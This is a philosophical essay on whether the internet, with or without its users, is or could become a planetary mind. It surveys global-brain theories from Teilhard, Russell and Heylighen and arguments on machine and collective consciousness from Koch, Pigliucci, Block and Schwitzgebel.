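# Whether the Internet Is or Could Become a Planetary Mind

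## What the claim says and what would count as a mind

A planetary mind would be a single mind whose body is the global computer network, possibly including the people who use it. Writers have likened the network to a brain since the 1980s. Some hold that people and the network already think together as one system. Others think the network could come to have experiences of its own. Critics regard the internet as a medium that carries thoughts between minds, as the post carries letters. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "internet", "brain" and "mind" in different senses.

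### The network and the brain

The internet is the physical network of computers and cables, together with the protocols (shared rules for addressing and formatting data) that let any machine on it exchange data with any other. It began in 1969, when the US Advanced Research Projects Agency linked computers at distant research institutions, and it grew as other networks joined. The web came later and runs on the internet. It consists of pages, the links between them and the services people reach through them. In 1990 a group at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, worked out how a file on one computer could refer directly to a file on another, as the British writer Peter Russell recounts in *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter of his book on the subject. Email, internet telephony and file-sharing also use the internet, and Explain that Stuff's *The Internet and the brain* warns lay readers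 against confusing the web with the internet. Two pages one click apart may be stored on different continents, so we can learn little about the cables by studying the links.

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. The cell body adds up these signals and, if the total is high enough, sends a pulse along another fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's output acts on the next neuron. Synapses can excite or inhibit the receiving cell, and their strength changes with use. Cells that are often active together come to drive each other more strongly, a pattern neuroscientists call Hebb's rule. This learning produces groups of cells that respond together to a stimulus. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) estimates that the human cortex, the part of the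 brain responsible for perceiving and thinking, has about ten billion neurons, with no more than three to five synapses separating any two of them.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a planetary mind is older than the internet. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), the French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a mesh of economic and mental ties closing around humanity. He called the layer of human thought that surrounds the Earth the noosphere. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review by Francis Heylighen (2011), explains that Teilhard believed evolution raises complexity and consciousness together, so he expected the growing mesh to end in a kind of super-consciousness. Russell's *The Global Brain* (1982, published in Britain as *The Awakening Earth*) gave the idea its present name. Russell argued that a new level of organisation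 tends to appear once about ten billion units are tightly but flexibly coupled, as with the atoms in a simple cell or the neurons in the cortex, and that the human population was approaching this number. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) extended the argument to computers, which in their version process information alongside people as well as connecting them. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) turned the metaphor into a design for a web whose links would strengthen with use.

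Heylighen calls Russell's argument a coarse analogy and points out that the human brain has closer to a hundred billion neurons than ten billion. This correction is less damaging than it looks, because the higher figure covers the whole brain and the lower one only the cortex. In *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain*, Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues replied that a factor of ten hardly matters in complex systems, that many neurons take no part in thinking, and that faster communication could lower the critical number. Their reply saves the analogy, but if the threshold can move by a factor of ten in either direction, humanity may have crossed it long ago or may never reach it, and we can't tell which from the size of the population.

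### Which body the mind would have

When writers say that the internet will "wake up", some mean that software will become a mind, and others mean that civilisation will. The American mathematician Ben Goertzel, who wrote in the 1990s that a global Web mind was "coming soon", drew the distinction most clearly. His global Web mind is an intelligent software system that spreads across the network. At first it would be physically separate from human beings, who would interact with it through their screens, and its memory would be the pages that people have written. A global societal mind, which is what Russell meant, is composed of humanity itself, supported by communications technology. Goertzel counted both as kinds of global brain and expected each to encourage the other. Software that learns from what people do online makes those people part of how it works, and a societal mind would be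 unlikely to form without a network.

Another candidate is the machinery alone, meaning the computers, cables and routing rules, regardless of what the data are about. None of the early global-brain writers argued for it. But "the internet is conscious" literally refers to this machinery, and anyone who ties consciousness to physical structure has to consider it.

If everybody stopped using the network for a day but left the power on, a mind made of the machinery, or of software running on it, could carry on, while a mind made of people and machines together would have lost most of its working parts. What plays the role of a neuron also depends on what the mind is made of. Mayer-Kress and Barczys compare a user at a workstation to a neuron, the network lines to axons and dendrites, and a packet of data to the signal that crosses a synapse. Heylighen and Bollen treat documents as the units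 and compare the links between them to associations between ideas in memory. A defender of the claim who switches between these schemes mid-argument can claim the strengths of both, such as the users' intelligence and the web's measurable link structure, without showing that any one system has them all.

### Four claims of rising strength

The mildest claim is that the network is organised like a brain. *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, says that the web already resembles a brain in a number of ways and is likely to do so more. If the claim is true, we should find a mixture of local and long-distance connections, regions that specialise, and connections that grow stronger or weaker through use. Mayer-Kress and Barczys also predicted brief bursts of synchronous activity across the network, because in the brain such bursts seem to bind separate features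 into one perception. They admitted that it was unclear what synchrony would mean on the internet. A burst of traffic would also be hard to interpret, because users who all react to the same news will produce one whether or not the network perceives anything. If the claim is false, the network will resemble a brain only in ways that road systems and airline routes also do. The evidence of the 1990s was mixed. Mayer-Kress and Barczys counted 25 relay steps between Japan and Germany, compared with the handful of synapses between two neurons, and Heylighen and Bollen conceded that the web of 1996 could not learn by itself, since people had to add every document and link.

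A larger claim is that the network thinks collectively, meaning that the whole solves problems its members could not solve separately. This can be tested by keeping the members and changing the connections. If the network does think collectively, its advantage should shrink when links are removed, and it should exceed what anyone could get by adding up separate efforts. If not, the whole will do as well as its best members, or as well as many people dividing a job. Mayer-Kress and Barczys cite a case in which collective thinking is easily confused with divided labour. Some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries, working with students at MIT, took about eight months to crack a code problem called RSA-129, which required factoring a very large number. The network made this coordinated global effort possible, but most of the work in such a task splits into portions that separate computers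 can handle on their own. The case is therefore weak evidence that the network itself was thinking.

A still stronger claim is that the network is an agent: it has its own representations and aims and acts on them, and so wants things in at least a thin sense. If this is true, we would see the network as a whole hold to a course through disturbances and correct itself when it strayed, even where this suited no particular user, company or state. We would also predict events better from the network's aims than from those of its members. If it is false, whatever looks like a purpose will trace back to particular users, companies or states, and conflicts between them will stay unsettled. The early writers did not claim that the network was already an agent. Heylighen and Bollen treated agency as an open problem. They thought a social superorganism would need one overarching system of values to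 steer the whole, saw huge obstacles to it, and declined to predict the outcome.

The strongest claim is that the network has experiences, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the network. Behaviour alone will not settle this, because a network full of human writing could produce fluent reports of feelings by recombining what people have written about theirs. The evidence to look for depends on which theory of consciousness is right, since under each theory, experience requires a particular structure or process. Mayer-Kress and Barczys left the matter as a question. They also asked whether we would notice, given that a single neuron presumably knows nothing of the thoughts it helps to produce. They offered an answer from Russell. A cell in a healthy body, if it were aware, would notice only that oxygen and food kept arriving when it needed them, so users might notice only that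 things had begun to go unusually well. This is a poor test, because better search engines and better logistics would have the same effect without a mind.

Each of these claims is more ambitious than the one before, but does not strictly imply the earlier ones. On some theories, a system could have experiences without having any aims, and a well-run company may be an agent, although few people think it feels anything.

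Measurements of the present network can test whether it is a mind, but not whether it could become one. We have to judge the second claim by the mechanism its author proposes and by what the author says is still missing. The early literature offers little detail on either. Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected a sudden transition once four quantities were high enough: the number of nodes, the connections per node, the type of connection and the level of activity. Apart from Russell's figure of ten billion, they gave no values for these quantities, so no observation could prove their forecast wrong. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that no proposal he had read was very clear about how the network would learn, think or solve problems. He and Bollen tried to fill that gap.

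### Emergence and functionalism

Nearly all these authors rely on emergence, the appearance in a whole of properties that none of its parts has alone. Philosophers distinguish a weak form from a strong one. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, even though we may have to run or simulate the process to find out. Traffic jams are one example. Heylighen and Bollen describe another, an experiment in which they started with a web of randomly connected words and let the links adapt to users' choices. The words formed a network of related meanings. No user had planned it, but it isn't mysterious, because the experimenters had written the rules. A property is strongly emergent if it would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Whether anything in nature is strongly emergent is disputed, and consciousness is the usual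 candidate.

Brain-like organisation, collective thinking and agency require only weak emergence. We already know of cases in which simple units produce organised behaviour, and the question is whether the internet is another. Experience is harder to establish. If it is strongly emergent, we cannot deduce that the network has it, however much we know about the nodes and links, and a comparison with the brain gives us at best a reason to suspect that it does.

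Functionalism offers a way around this by holding that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on its material. If functionalism is correct, silicon and glass fibre are no obstacle, and the question is whether the network has the right organisation. If minds instead need living tissue or some other particular physical make-up, the machines would lack a mind even if their organisation matched perfectly.

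In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that minds have physical explanations, so people will eventually build conscious machines. He expects these machines to develop in the internet's servers and to form a global brain together with people and the network. His premise is weaker than functionalism, since a physical explanation of mind might still depend on the chemistry of cells. The last step of the argument also has a gap. A conscious program on a server would be a mind on the network, as a person at a keyboard is, but a planetary mind would require many such minds to form a single one.

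### What would make it one mind

Four criteria bear on that: integration, a self-model, coherent goals and experience.

Integration is the degree to which the state of each part depends on the other parts. Without it, there is no single thing that a thought could belong to. If two people in separate rooms each study half of a map, nobody has seen the whole map. Heylighen and Bollen also name integration as the first requirement for a brain-like network, but they mean that all parts can communicate through a shared protocol, which the internet achieves by design. Two computers that could exchange messages but never do would meet that requirement, yet they would have no integration in the stricter sense that matters for a mind. Integrated information theory defines a quantity, phi, to measure integration in this stricter sense.

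A self-model is a system's representation of itself as a whole, which it uses to regulate itself. A brain tracks the body's posture, temperature and needs, and uses this information to keep the body functioning. A network might store information about everything on Earth and still contain nothing that represents the network as a whole. It would then have no way to treat damage in one region as damage to itself, and we would have little reason to say it had a self.

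Goals are coherent when they constrain one another. A person with conflicting impulses has only one body, and so must reconcile them enough to settle on one action at a time. Internet users, however, can pursue incompatible aims indefinitely, and some can benefit from the cooperation of others without contributing. Heylighen gives this free-rider problem as a reason why humanity does not yet count as a superorganism.

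Experience differs from the other three because no instrument registers it directly, yet it is part of what we want to know. A system that had integration, a self-model and coherent goals without experience would still be a mind in the thin, functional sense. For many people, though, whether a system matters for its own sake depends on whether it feels anything. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who described society as an organism, wrote in a passage quoted by Heylighen that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal but diffused throughout a society. If the same holds for people and machines together, the network already contains a great deal of experience, but only the people in it have that experience.

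## The view that people and the network already think as one system

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has worked out the fullest version of this view. He defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact over the internet. He uses "agent" for anything that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal, including a person, a company or a robot. "Distributed" means that the ability to solve a problem depends on how the agents are connected, and that no single agent has all of it.

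People and computers together already do some of what a brain does, without the network having to be conscious, and Heylighen expects them to get better at it. But in 2007 he called the internet an embryonic global brain, and in 2011 he thought even Wikipedia was still far from an active, autonomous one.

### Society as a superorganism

A superorganism is a living system whose members are themselves organisms, such as an ant colony. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, treats human society as one. He uses the biologists Maturana and Varela's definition of life as autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes keeps producing its own components. A cell, for example, makes the molecules it consists of. In society, people raise more people with the help of tools, and use tools to make other tools. No country or firm does this entirely alone, because each one imports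 goods, people or knowledge. Heylighen takes the whole planet as the unit because global society comes much closer to producing all its own components, although it still relies on trees and fossil fuels it did not make.

A self-producing system also has to detect disturbances and correct for them, which is the job of a nervous system. Heylighen adapts a scheme by the systems theorist James Grier Miller to show which parts of society do this. Reporters and researchers act as the senses, experts and politicians interpret what comes in, libraries and schools hold the memory, and governments, voters and markets decide. These roles existed before the internet, but as trade and communication became easier, a poor harvest in one country began to affect production in a second and share prices in a third. Society had more to keep track of, and computers took over some of this work. In 2007 Heylighen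 thought the network already handled much of society's communication and memory but still did little of the sensing, interpreting and acting.

He uses the market as an example of control without a controller. When a good runs short, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls back. This loop keeps supply close to demand, much as a thermostat keeps a room close to a set temperature, but no one person sets the market's target, which comes from the combined wishes of all consumers. The example shows that a system can regulate itself with no one in charge, but it is weaker evidence that the system thinks, since a thermostat also regulates.

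Heylighen asks how useful it is to model society as an organism, without insisting that it literally is one. He says people are less like ants than like the cells of sponges and slime moulds, which can also survive alone. He can therefore build a theory on the superorganism and still deny that humanity counts as one yet. But even a good model of society as an organism would not prove that society is alive.

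### Traces in a shared medium

Millions of people who have never met can't agree on a plan, so the theory needs another way for them to coordinate. Heylighen's answer is stigmergy, a term from the study of termites and other social insects. One agent changes the surroundings it shares with others, and the change prompts another agent to act. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives the example of an animal that flattens tall grass as it crosses a field. Other animals follow because the walking is easier there, and they flatten the grass further until a path forms that none of them intended. The animals shape the paths at first, but a stable network of paths eventually steers the animals. Heylighen expects the internet to go through the same reversal, from a medium that people use to a "mediator" that coordinates what they do.

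Some traces only rank options that already exist, which Heylighen calls quantitative stigmergy. Ants that find food leave a scent on the trail, and the trails that most often lead to food smell strongest. On the web, people who find a page useful link to it from their own pages, and Google's PageRank algorithm uses those links to measure the page's importance. In qualitative stigmergy, an agent adds something new, as a wasp does when it builds another cell onto a nest, changing what the next wasp can build.

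Wikipedia is Heylighen's main human example of the qualitative kind. A reader notices a gap or a mistake in an article and edits it, and the edited text prompts someone else to correct, extend or revert it. The site keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad deletion. Heylighen says a few dozen people from different parts of the world have typically worked on an article, generally without ever communicating except through the text. When two of them disagree, they may overwrite each other repeatedly until a compromise appears, sometimes from a third person. This process tends to preserve good passages and remove poor ones.

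He goes too far when he says that the process needs no hierarchical control or direct communication. Wikipedia's editors argue on discussion pages, and its administrators can lock an article or block a user. Still, nobody planned the encyclopedia article by article, and much of the coordination does happen through the text.

The web also works as a shared memory, because traces stay where people leave them. Heylighen thinks this avoids part of the free-rider problem. Knowledge does not run out when people share it, so a reader who never contributes takes very little from the others. Someone who publishes a program or a set of photographs may also gain a reputation, suggestions and corrections. The argument doesn't apply to fish stocks or clean air, which people can use up, so we should expect the web to be much better at pooling what people know than at getting them to act together.

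A memory is also of little use if nobody can find anything in it. Heylighen admitted in 2007 that a discovery published online was more likely to get buried under irrelevant material than to change the world. His theory therefore depends on ranking information as much as on storing it.

### Problems passed from agent to agent

Thinking takes more than storing and ranking, and Heylighen models the active part on neural networks, where activity spreads from one cell to the next. His paper *Challenge Propagation* extends this idea to agents who pass problems to one another. A challenge is any situation that prompts an agent to act because acting would leave it better off than doing nothing, so opportunities count as well as dangers. If an agent can deal with only part of a challenge, the rest becomes a challenge for another agent. For example, an architect can draw a house but not build it,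 and the finished plan gives the builder, the carpenter and the plumber something to act on. The process ends when nothing is left to do. In a passage that appears in Athabasca University's *challenge propagation*, Heylighen explains that a theory of this kind has to begin with the challenge and follow it through the group, rather than begin with the individual problem-solver.

Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, use an invented office to show how such a chain can amount to reasoning. John takes a request from a client (call it U) and recognises it as a case of V, but he knows nothing else about V, so he passes it to Ann. Ann knows that the crucial part of V is W, and that Barbara is the expert on W. Barbara sees that W entails X, a type of problem that Tom's department handles. Tom recommends dealing with X by doing Y, and Jane does it. In symbols:

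- John: U → V
- Ann: V → W
- Barbara: W → X
- Tom: X → Y

The office has got from U to Y, although nobody in it knew that U calls for Y.

Now suppose that Barbara is working in a different room and Ann can't reach her by phone. Everyone is still in the building and knows as much as before, but the client gets no answer. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections are part of what the office knows. This is the best argument for the view, because it keeps the people the same, changes only the links, and gets a different result. A car factory is a real example. No employee knows how to do every step of building a car, and a room full of people with the right skills would not produce one unless each person knew when to step in.

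A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that five people thought, one after another, and the office merely passed the results along. The disagreement is then about what thinking is. If thinking means getting from a problem to a suitable response by reliable steps, the office thought. If it also requires somebody who understands the whole chain, no person in the office did, and to say that the office thought we would also have to say, as Heylighen and Beigi are willing to, that it understood something nobody in it understood.

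### From a posted question to a stored answer

The office may keep no record once the client is satisfied, but the web usually keeps one. A hypothetical exchange on a public forum shows how the parts of the theory fit together. A gardener posts a photograph of her tomato plants and asks why the older leaves are turning yellow between the veins. One reader replies that this pattern usually means a shortage of magnesium. Another, who knows about fertilisers, adds that feeding tomatoes heavily with potassium makes it harder for them to take up magnesium, and the gardener confirms that she has been doing so. A third suggests cutting back on the feed and spraying the leaves with Epsom salts, which contain magnesium. A few weeks later, the gardener reports that the yellowing has stopped spreading.

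Her question is the challenge, and the replies are the inference. Different people trace the yellow leaves to missing magnesium, trace the shortage to the feed, and suggest a remedy. The thread is the memory. It records these steps during the discussion, so nobody has to work them out again, and afterwards it keeps the answer for anyone who looks. The system learns when other gardeners who find the thread useful link to it. Search engines that count links then rank it higher, and the next person with yellow leaves goes straight from the question to the remedy. Past use has changed how the system responds, and we would call this learning in an animal.

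The machines store and rank in this example, but all the inference takes place in people's heads. Heylighen's reply is that an individual's reasoning is less different from this than it seems. He draws on a school of psychology that describes the brain as a collection of specialised modules with few direct connections between them. A person who takes notes on a hard problem, or talks it through aloud, puts the output of some modules out into the world, where other modules can perceive it and carry on. With practice the person learns to do this silently. On this account, conscious reasoning is itself a kind of stigmergy, and web pages do for people what notes do for modules. (Heylighen connects this with global workspace theory.)

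The comparison is ingenious, but it relies on a disputed picture of the brain. It assumes that the brain's modules can hardly communicate with one another, which fits poorly with the short paths between neurons that Mayer-Kress and Barczys describe. If the modules communicate well without notes, note-taking helps people think but isn't a model of how thinking works.

### No controller, and perhaps no feeling

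Earlier visions of a planetary brain often gave it absolute power. Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), in which humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara that comes to do all the world's thinking. Heylighen, by contrast, writes in his historical review that no individual, organisation or machine controls the global brain. He also expects people to become freer as it develops, because parts that manage themselves well need less supervision. For example, a hospital that hires a cleaning firm has to say which rooms should be clean, but it can leave the methods to the firm.

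This hopeful forecast is in tension with Heylighen's own claim that the internet, once it has become a mediator, will "direct, and eventually control" the interactions between people to maximise the benefit of cooperation. Even without a controller, such a system could harm some of its members, just as a market can put a firm out of business.

The view does not require the network to feel anything. The forum could arrive at Epsom salts as a remedy for yellow leaves without having any experience. Gaston de Pawlowski's 1912 French novel, which Moynihan also discusses, goes further. It depicts a planetary organism that grows out of human exchange, enslaves the people it consists of, and experiences nothing.

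Heylighen's theory would allow him to be more consistent than he is here. He predicts a superorganism with a level of awareness that we cannot imagine, and he and Beigi say that even a stone "feels" gravity. But they mean very little by it. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking the intentional stance, which means describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires wherever this helps to predict what it will do. They say they are less interested in whether stones really have mental properties than in whether such descriptions are useful. Such a description can be useful without settling whether the system has any experience.

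### Versions that give AI the main part

Juan Antonio Valor, who teaches philosophy at the Complutense University of Madrid, gives artificial intelligence the role that Heylighen gives to people and their links. In an interview with the news agency EFE, published by Vanguardia as *¿Vivimos dentro adentro de un superorganismo digital?*, he argues that the intelligence of AI belongs to the internet as a whole and that individual devices are only terminals. He compares the network to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from bees that each respond only to local conditions. Programmers, users, language models, databases and sensors likewise have limited abilities on their own, but together they produce mass surveillance, driverless vehicles and new scientific findings.

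Valor agrees with Heylighen that the system has no centre and no overall plan, but he is less optimistic. Heylighen believes evolution tends towards cooperation, while Valor sees a blind process that gains power by making itself indispensable and whose overall effects nobody can answer for. But he adds that people have a similar power over the network because they are part of it. He also takes the possibility of experience more seriously than Heylighen does. He does not rule out that consciousness could emerge once the systems are complex enough, and warns that it might be so unlike ours that we would have trouble detecting it.

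His claim about where the intelligence lies is too strong. Someone can copy a language model onto a laptop, disconnect the laptop from the internet, and still get useful answers. The model would not exist without the text that millions of people put online, so the network helped produce its abilities, but the model keeps those abilities when it is disconnected.

In *Gaia Wakes* (2025), Topher McDougal expects a future planetary brain powered by AI. Gaia is the scientist James Lovelock's name for the Earth seen as a living organism that regulates its own temperature and atmosphere, so McDougal's title suggests a larger body than the human society Heylighen starts from. We can check Heylighen's proposal against Wikipedia or a search engine today, but Wikipedia's success tells us little about whether AI will one day give the Earth a brain.

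### Would a library count?

If passing problems along and storing the answers is enough for a mind, then every economy and every library is a mind too. Merchants were passing problems from one city to another long before there were computers, and libraries have stored solutions for even longer. If economies and libraries are not minds, the theory has left out whatever makes something a mind.

Its defenders choose the first option, but add that being a mind is a matter of degree. Heylighen already counts markets and libraries as parts of society's nervous system, and Moynihan writes that "Like it or not, a market is a kind of intelligence." Heylighen and Beigi see no strict boundary between systems that have mental qualities and systems that lack them. They distinguish only approximate levels: systems that simply react, systems whose response also depends on their internal state, systems that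 learn, and systems that think. A shelf of books would rank very low, because books do not act on anything. A library with its readers and cataloguers would rank higher. People using the web might rank higher still, because their searches and links change what the next person finds, often quickly and across the whole world.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the original claim less interesting. If even a stone has a trace of mind, we can conclude that the network has a mind without examining any network. We would want to know how much of a mind it has, and Heylighen and Beigi offer no unit for measuring that.

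Degrees also do not show that there is only one mind. Four people took part in the discussion of the tomato plants, and almost everybody else on the internet had nothing to do with it. The forum may have a small mind of its own, as may Wikipedia and the office with the missing expert, but these would be separate minds on the same network, like Hibbard's conscious programs. Heylighen treated the planet as a single unit because only global society comes close to producing all its own components, but that reason concerns how society maintains itself. A baker who depends on imported wheat belongs to the same economy as the farmer who grew it, yet they need not share a train of thought.

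## The view that the network could come to have experiences

Heylighen's theory does not depend on whether the network feels anything, but other writers think it might feel something. The neuroscientist Christof Koch reasoned from the size and wiring of the machinery. Philosophers who debate functionalism have reached the related conclusion that if organisation is what gives a system experiences, then a system whose parts are scattered across a continent could have them too.

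### Koch's transistor count

In a 2012 interview for Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?*, Koch, of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, said that it might already "feel like something" to be the internet. He meant the machinery without its users. He said that a single computer feels nothing, just as a single nerve cell feels nothing, but 100 billion nerve cells together can feel pain and see blue. He thought a large power failure might be the network's equivalent of pain.

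His book of that year, *Consciousness*, gives the calculation behind this. Koch multiplied several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each, which makes roughly 10^18 transistors (three billion times 300 million, for instance, is 9 × 10^17). He put the number of synapses in a human brain at about 10^15, a thousand times fewer. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Internet Has Feelings, Too*, he instead spoke of a couple of billion computers with a couple of billion transistors each, which makes 4 × 10^18. In January 2014, his Scientific American article *Is Consciousness Universal?* put the total at 10^19, as many as the synapses of 10,000 people.

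The arithmetic is correct, but a transistor is not equivalent to a synapse. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others, and its behaviour doesn't change with use. A synapse does change in strength with use, so it also stores a little of what the brain has learned. A computer needs many transistors to do the same. One common kind of fast memory uses six transistors per bit, so storing a single synaptic strength to eight bits of precision takes 48. Dividing 10^18 by 48 reduces the thousandfold lead to about twentyfold, even before counting the transistors needed to combine the signals. However, a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires at most once every few milliseconds, so one circuit could do the work of many synapses in turn. The count therefore shows, at most, that the internet has enough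 components.

In his later writing, Koch gives less weight to the number of components. In the 2014 article he says he cannot see how bigger brains or more complex neurons could bridge the gap between unconscious and conscious states. By that reasoning, more transistors would not bridge it either. Following integrated information theory, he argues that consciousness depends on integration. His laptop's hard disk can hold more than his lifetime's memories, but nothing in the machine connects the toddler in one family photograph with the teenager in another. He concludes only that the idea of the internet having experiences is "completely speculative" but conceivable.

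Ten years later he was more definite about computers. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024), he says that machines in which one transistor talks to only two or three others will never be conscious, because the brain is connected in a radically different way. He was discussing the hardware that runs language models, but the internet mostly links machines of the same kind. A defender of the view that the internet could have experiences could answer that the cables add connections between whole computers. That might be so, but the defender would then have to measure those connections, and the number of transistors would no longer matter.

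In his 2012 book, Koch also foresees billions of people and their computers joined in a "planetary Übermind", in a passage Popova quotes in *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable*. The transistor count gives this idea little support, since much of the thinking would happen in people.

### Pigliucci's reply

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci responded to the Slate interview in an article that also appeared on Science 2.0. If complexity were enough, he asks, shouldn't ecosystems be conscious? A forest contains a huge number of interacting parts, and few people think it feels anything. He adds that even for a functionalist, consciousness requires a particular type of complexity. Pigliucci suspects that when Koch says the internet could be conscious "in principle", Koch means only that he can't think of a reason why it couldn't be.

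This objection refutes the argument from the count alone. It is weaker against Koch's 2014 position, which already denies that a heap of sand or a galaxy has experiences, because neither is integrated. By then both men held that the kind of complexity matters, but they disagreed about whether anyone knows which kind matters.

Pigliucci also suspects that the material matters for consciousness. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, that a computer can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis and still produce no sugar. Koch made the same point in 2024, saying that a simulated rainstorm never gets anything wet. Both examples count more against conscious software, such as Goertzel's global Web mind or the programs that Hibbard expects on servers, than against conscious hardware. The internet, as Koch first described it, was not simulating a brain, and the currents in its chips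 are as real as those in nerve cells. They would still have to be the right sort of physical process. Pigliucci admits that several materials might work, and he does not claim to know whether these currents qualify.

### A nation wired up as a brain

Functionalists expect a system's material to make no difference to whether it has experiences. In 1978, the American philosopher Ned Block challenged this view in *Troubles with Functionalism* by imagining a system that has the right organisation but seems to most people to have no experiences.

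Block considers a version of functionalism that describes a mind by a machine table, which is a list of rules of the form "if the system is in state S and receives input I, it produces output O and moves to state T". He imagines a body like a human one whose head contains a crowd of little men. Lights in the head show incoming nerve signals, buttons send outgoing ones, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man follows one rule. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. No man needs to understand anything beyond his own rule, but if the men cover every rule in a particular person's table, the body will behave as that person would.

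Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, about a billion people at the time. Each person carries a two-way radio, satellites display the state card, and the whole country runs the body for an hour. Functionalism implies that the system then has a mind like the person's, with the same pains. Block thinks there is at least an initial doubt that it feels anything. He calls this the absent qualia argument, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience.

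The slowness of the system is a weak objection, because we could imagine meeting intelligent beings who lived so slowly that we noticed their conversation only in time-lapse films. The size of the population is a stronger objection. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a system as complex as a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men. The number is this large because a machine table needs a rule for each combination of circumstances, and a hundred million on-off elements have about 10^30,000,000 combinations. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd that large. But their objection applies to the machine table. If each person instead played the part of one neuron, 100 billion people would be enough, and most of us would still hesitate to say that the crowd as a whole was in pain.

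Block admits that a brain does not look like something that could have experiences either, but he says we know that we have brains and that we have experiences. That gives us a reason to believe this of brains, but no reason to rule out everything else. His case therefore rests on a rule about evidence, set out in the excerpt published as *The China Brain*. We should not accept a doctrine with an absurd conclusion if nothing independently supports the conclusion, nothing explains the absurdity away, and we had no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. Functionalists think they do have a good reason, which is that intelligent aliens without human brains could surely feel pain.

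### Squids, ants and the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel builds on that thought about aliens. By materialism he means the view that people have experiences because the matter they are made of is organised in the right way. He argues that a materialist who accepts that rabbits and intelligent aliens have experiences should probably accept that some nations do too.

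His first aliens, the Sirian supersquids, are as intelligent as people. Most of a squid's brain is in nodes spread along its thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. The squids have evolved the ability to detach their limbs, which can roam the sea while still exchanging signals, so one squid's thinking happens in many places at once. They report a single stream of experience and write philosophy about it. If we believe them, a system can have a mind even when its parts are physically separate.

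The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths. They settle on Earth, go to school, join companies and win elections, though they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Each anthead's head and hump contain ten million insects, whose interactions produce everything the animal says and does. The antheads love Shakespeare's plays, though no individual insect has any idea of Shakespeare. If we would call the antheads conscious before learning about the insects, Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to change our minds afterwards. He adds that both planets could have animals built on the same plans but no cleverer than rabbits, so his argument does not depend on the system being highly intelligent.

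He then asks us to look at the United States as a planet-sized alien might, as one scattered thing with people among its parts. He begins with the quantity of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 10^3 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections (a tenth of Koch's figure). The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells per eye. Since most of what Americans see is the work of other people, Schwitzgebel counts one three-hundredth of this stimulation as communication between them:

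3 × 10^8 × 10^8 × 1/300 = 10^14

This comparison is looser than Koch's, because glancing at a wall that somebody painted barely counts as receiving a message from them. But Schwitzgebel needs the figure only to show that a lack of information exchange would not rule out the country's being conscious, and he points out that a mouse has experiences with fewer than 10^8 neurons.

Schwitzgebel thinks the organisation of the traffic matters more than its volume. Even a download of 10^17 bits a second, he says, would presumably not be conscious by itself. The information has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, perhaps with some self-monitoring, and he finds both in the United States. Its army goes round mountains, and the country looks out for dangerous asteroids, counts its own population through the Census Bureau and announces its positions through the State Department. He thinks each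 of these probably takes at least as much intelligence as a hamster has. The examples are persuasive evidence of agency, but a critic can accept that the country perceives and reports in this functional sense and still ask whether the functions bring feeling with them. Schwitzgebel answers that materialists cite the same functions when they explain why rabbits feel.

### From the nation to the internet

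Much of Schwitzgebel's argument carries over to the internet. If a squid could have experiences even though its limbs are detached and linked by radio-like signals, then being spread across continents and linked by optical fibre doesn't rule out experiences in a network. Schwitzgebel even counts the nation's computers as possible parts of its body. But his argument doesn't support the idea that the internet's machinery has experiences now. Although the machinery moves huge amounts of information, he requires that information to guide the behaviour of the whole, and the internet has no army, census or department that announces its position. Routing software does steer data around broken cables, but this is much less self-maintenance than Schwitzgebel attributes to the nation.

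If we include the users, the system gains the plans and self-descriptions of several billion people. But those people coordinate mostly within countries, companies and other groups. Schwitzgebel remarks in passing that the United States may behave more richly than humanity as a whole. If so, a planetary system of people and machines would be a weaker candidate for a mind than a national one.

It is also hard to say what would count as perception or action for the network. Block's China has an artificial body, so we know which signals come from its senses and which control its movements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists need an account of inputs and outputs abstract enough to include strange aliens, yet strict enough to exclude things like the economy of Bolivia. A search query could be an input to the internet, a signal between two of its parts or the private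 business of one user. Until defenders of the view choose one of these readings, we can't compare the internet's organisation with that of any known mind.

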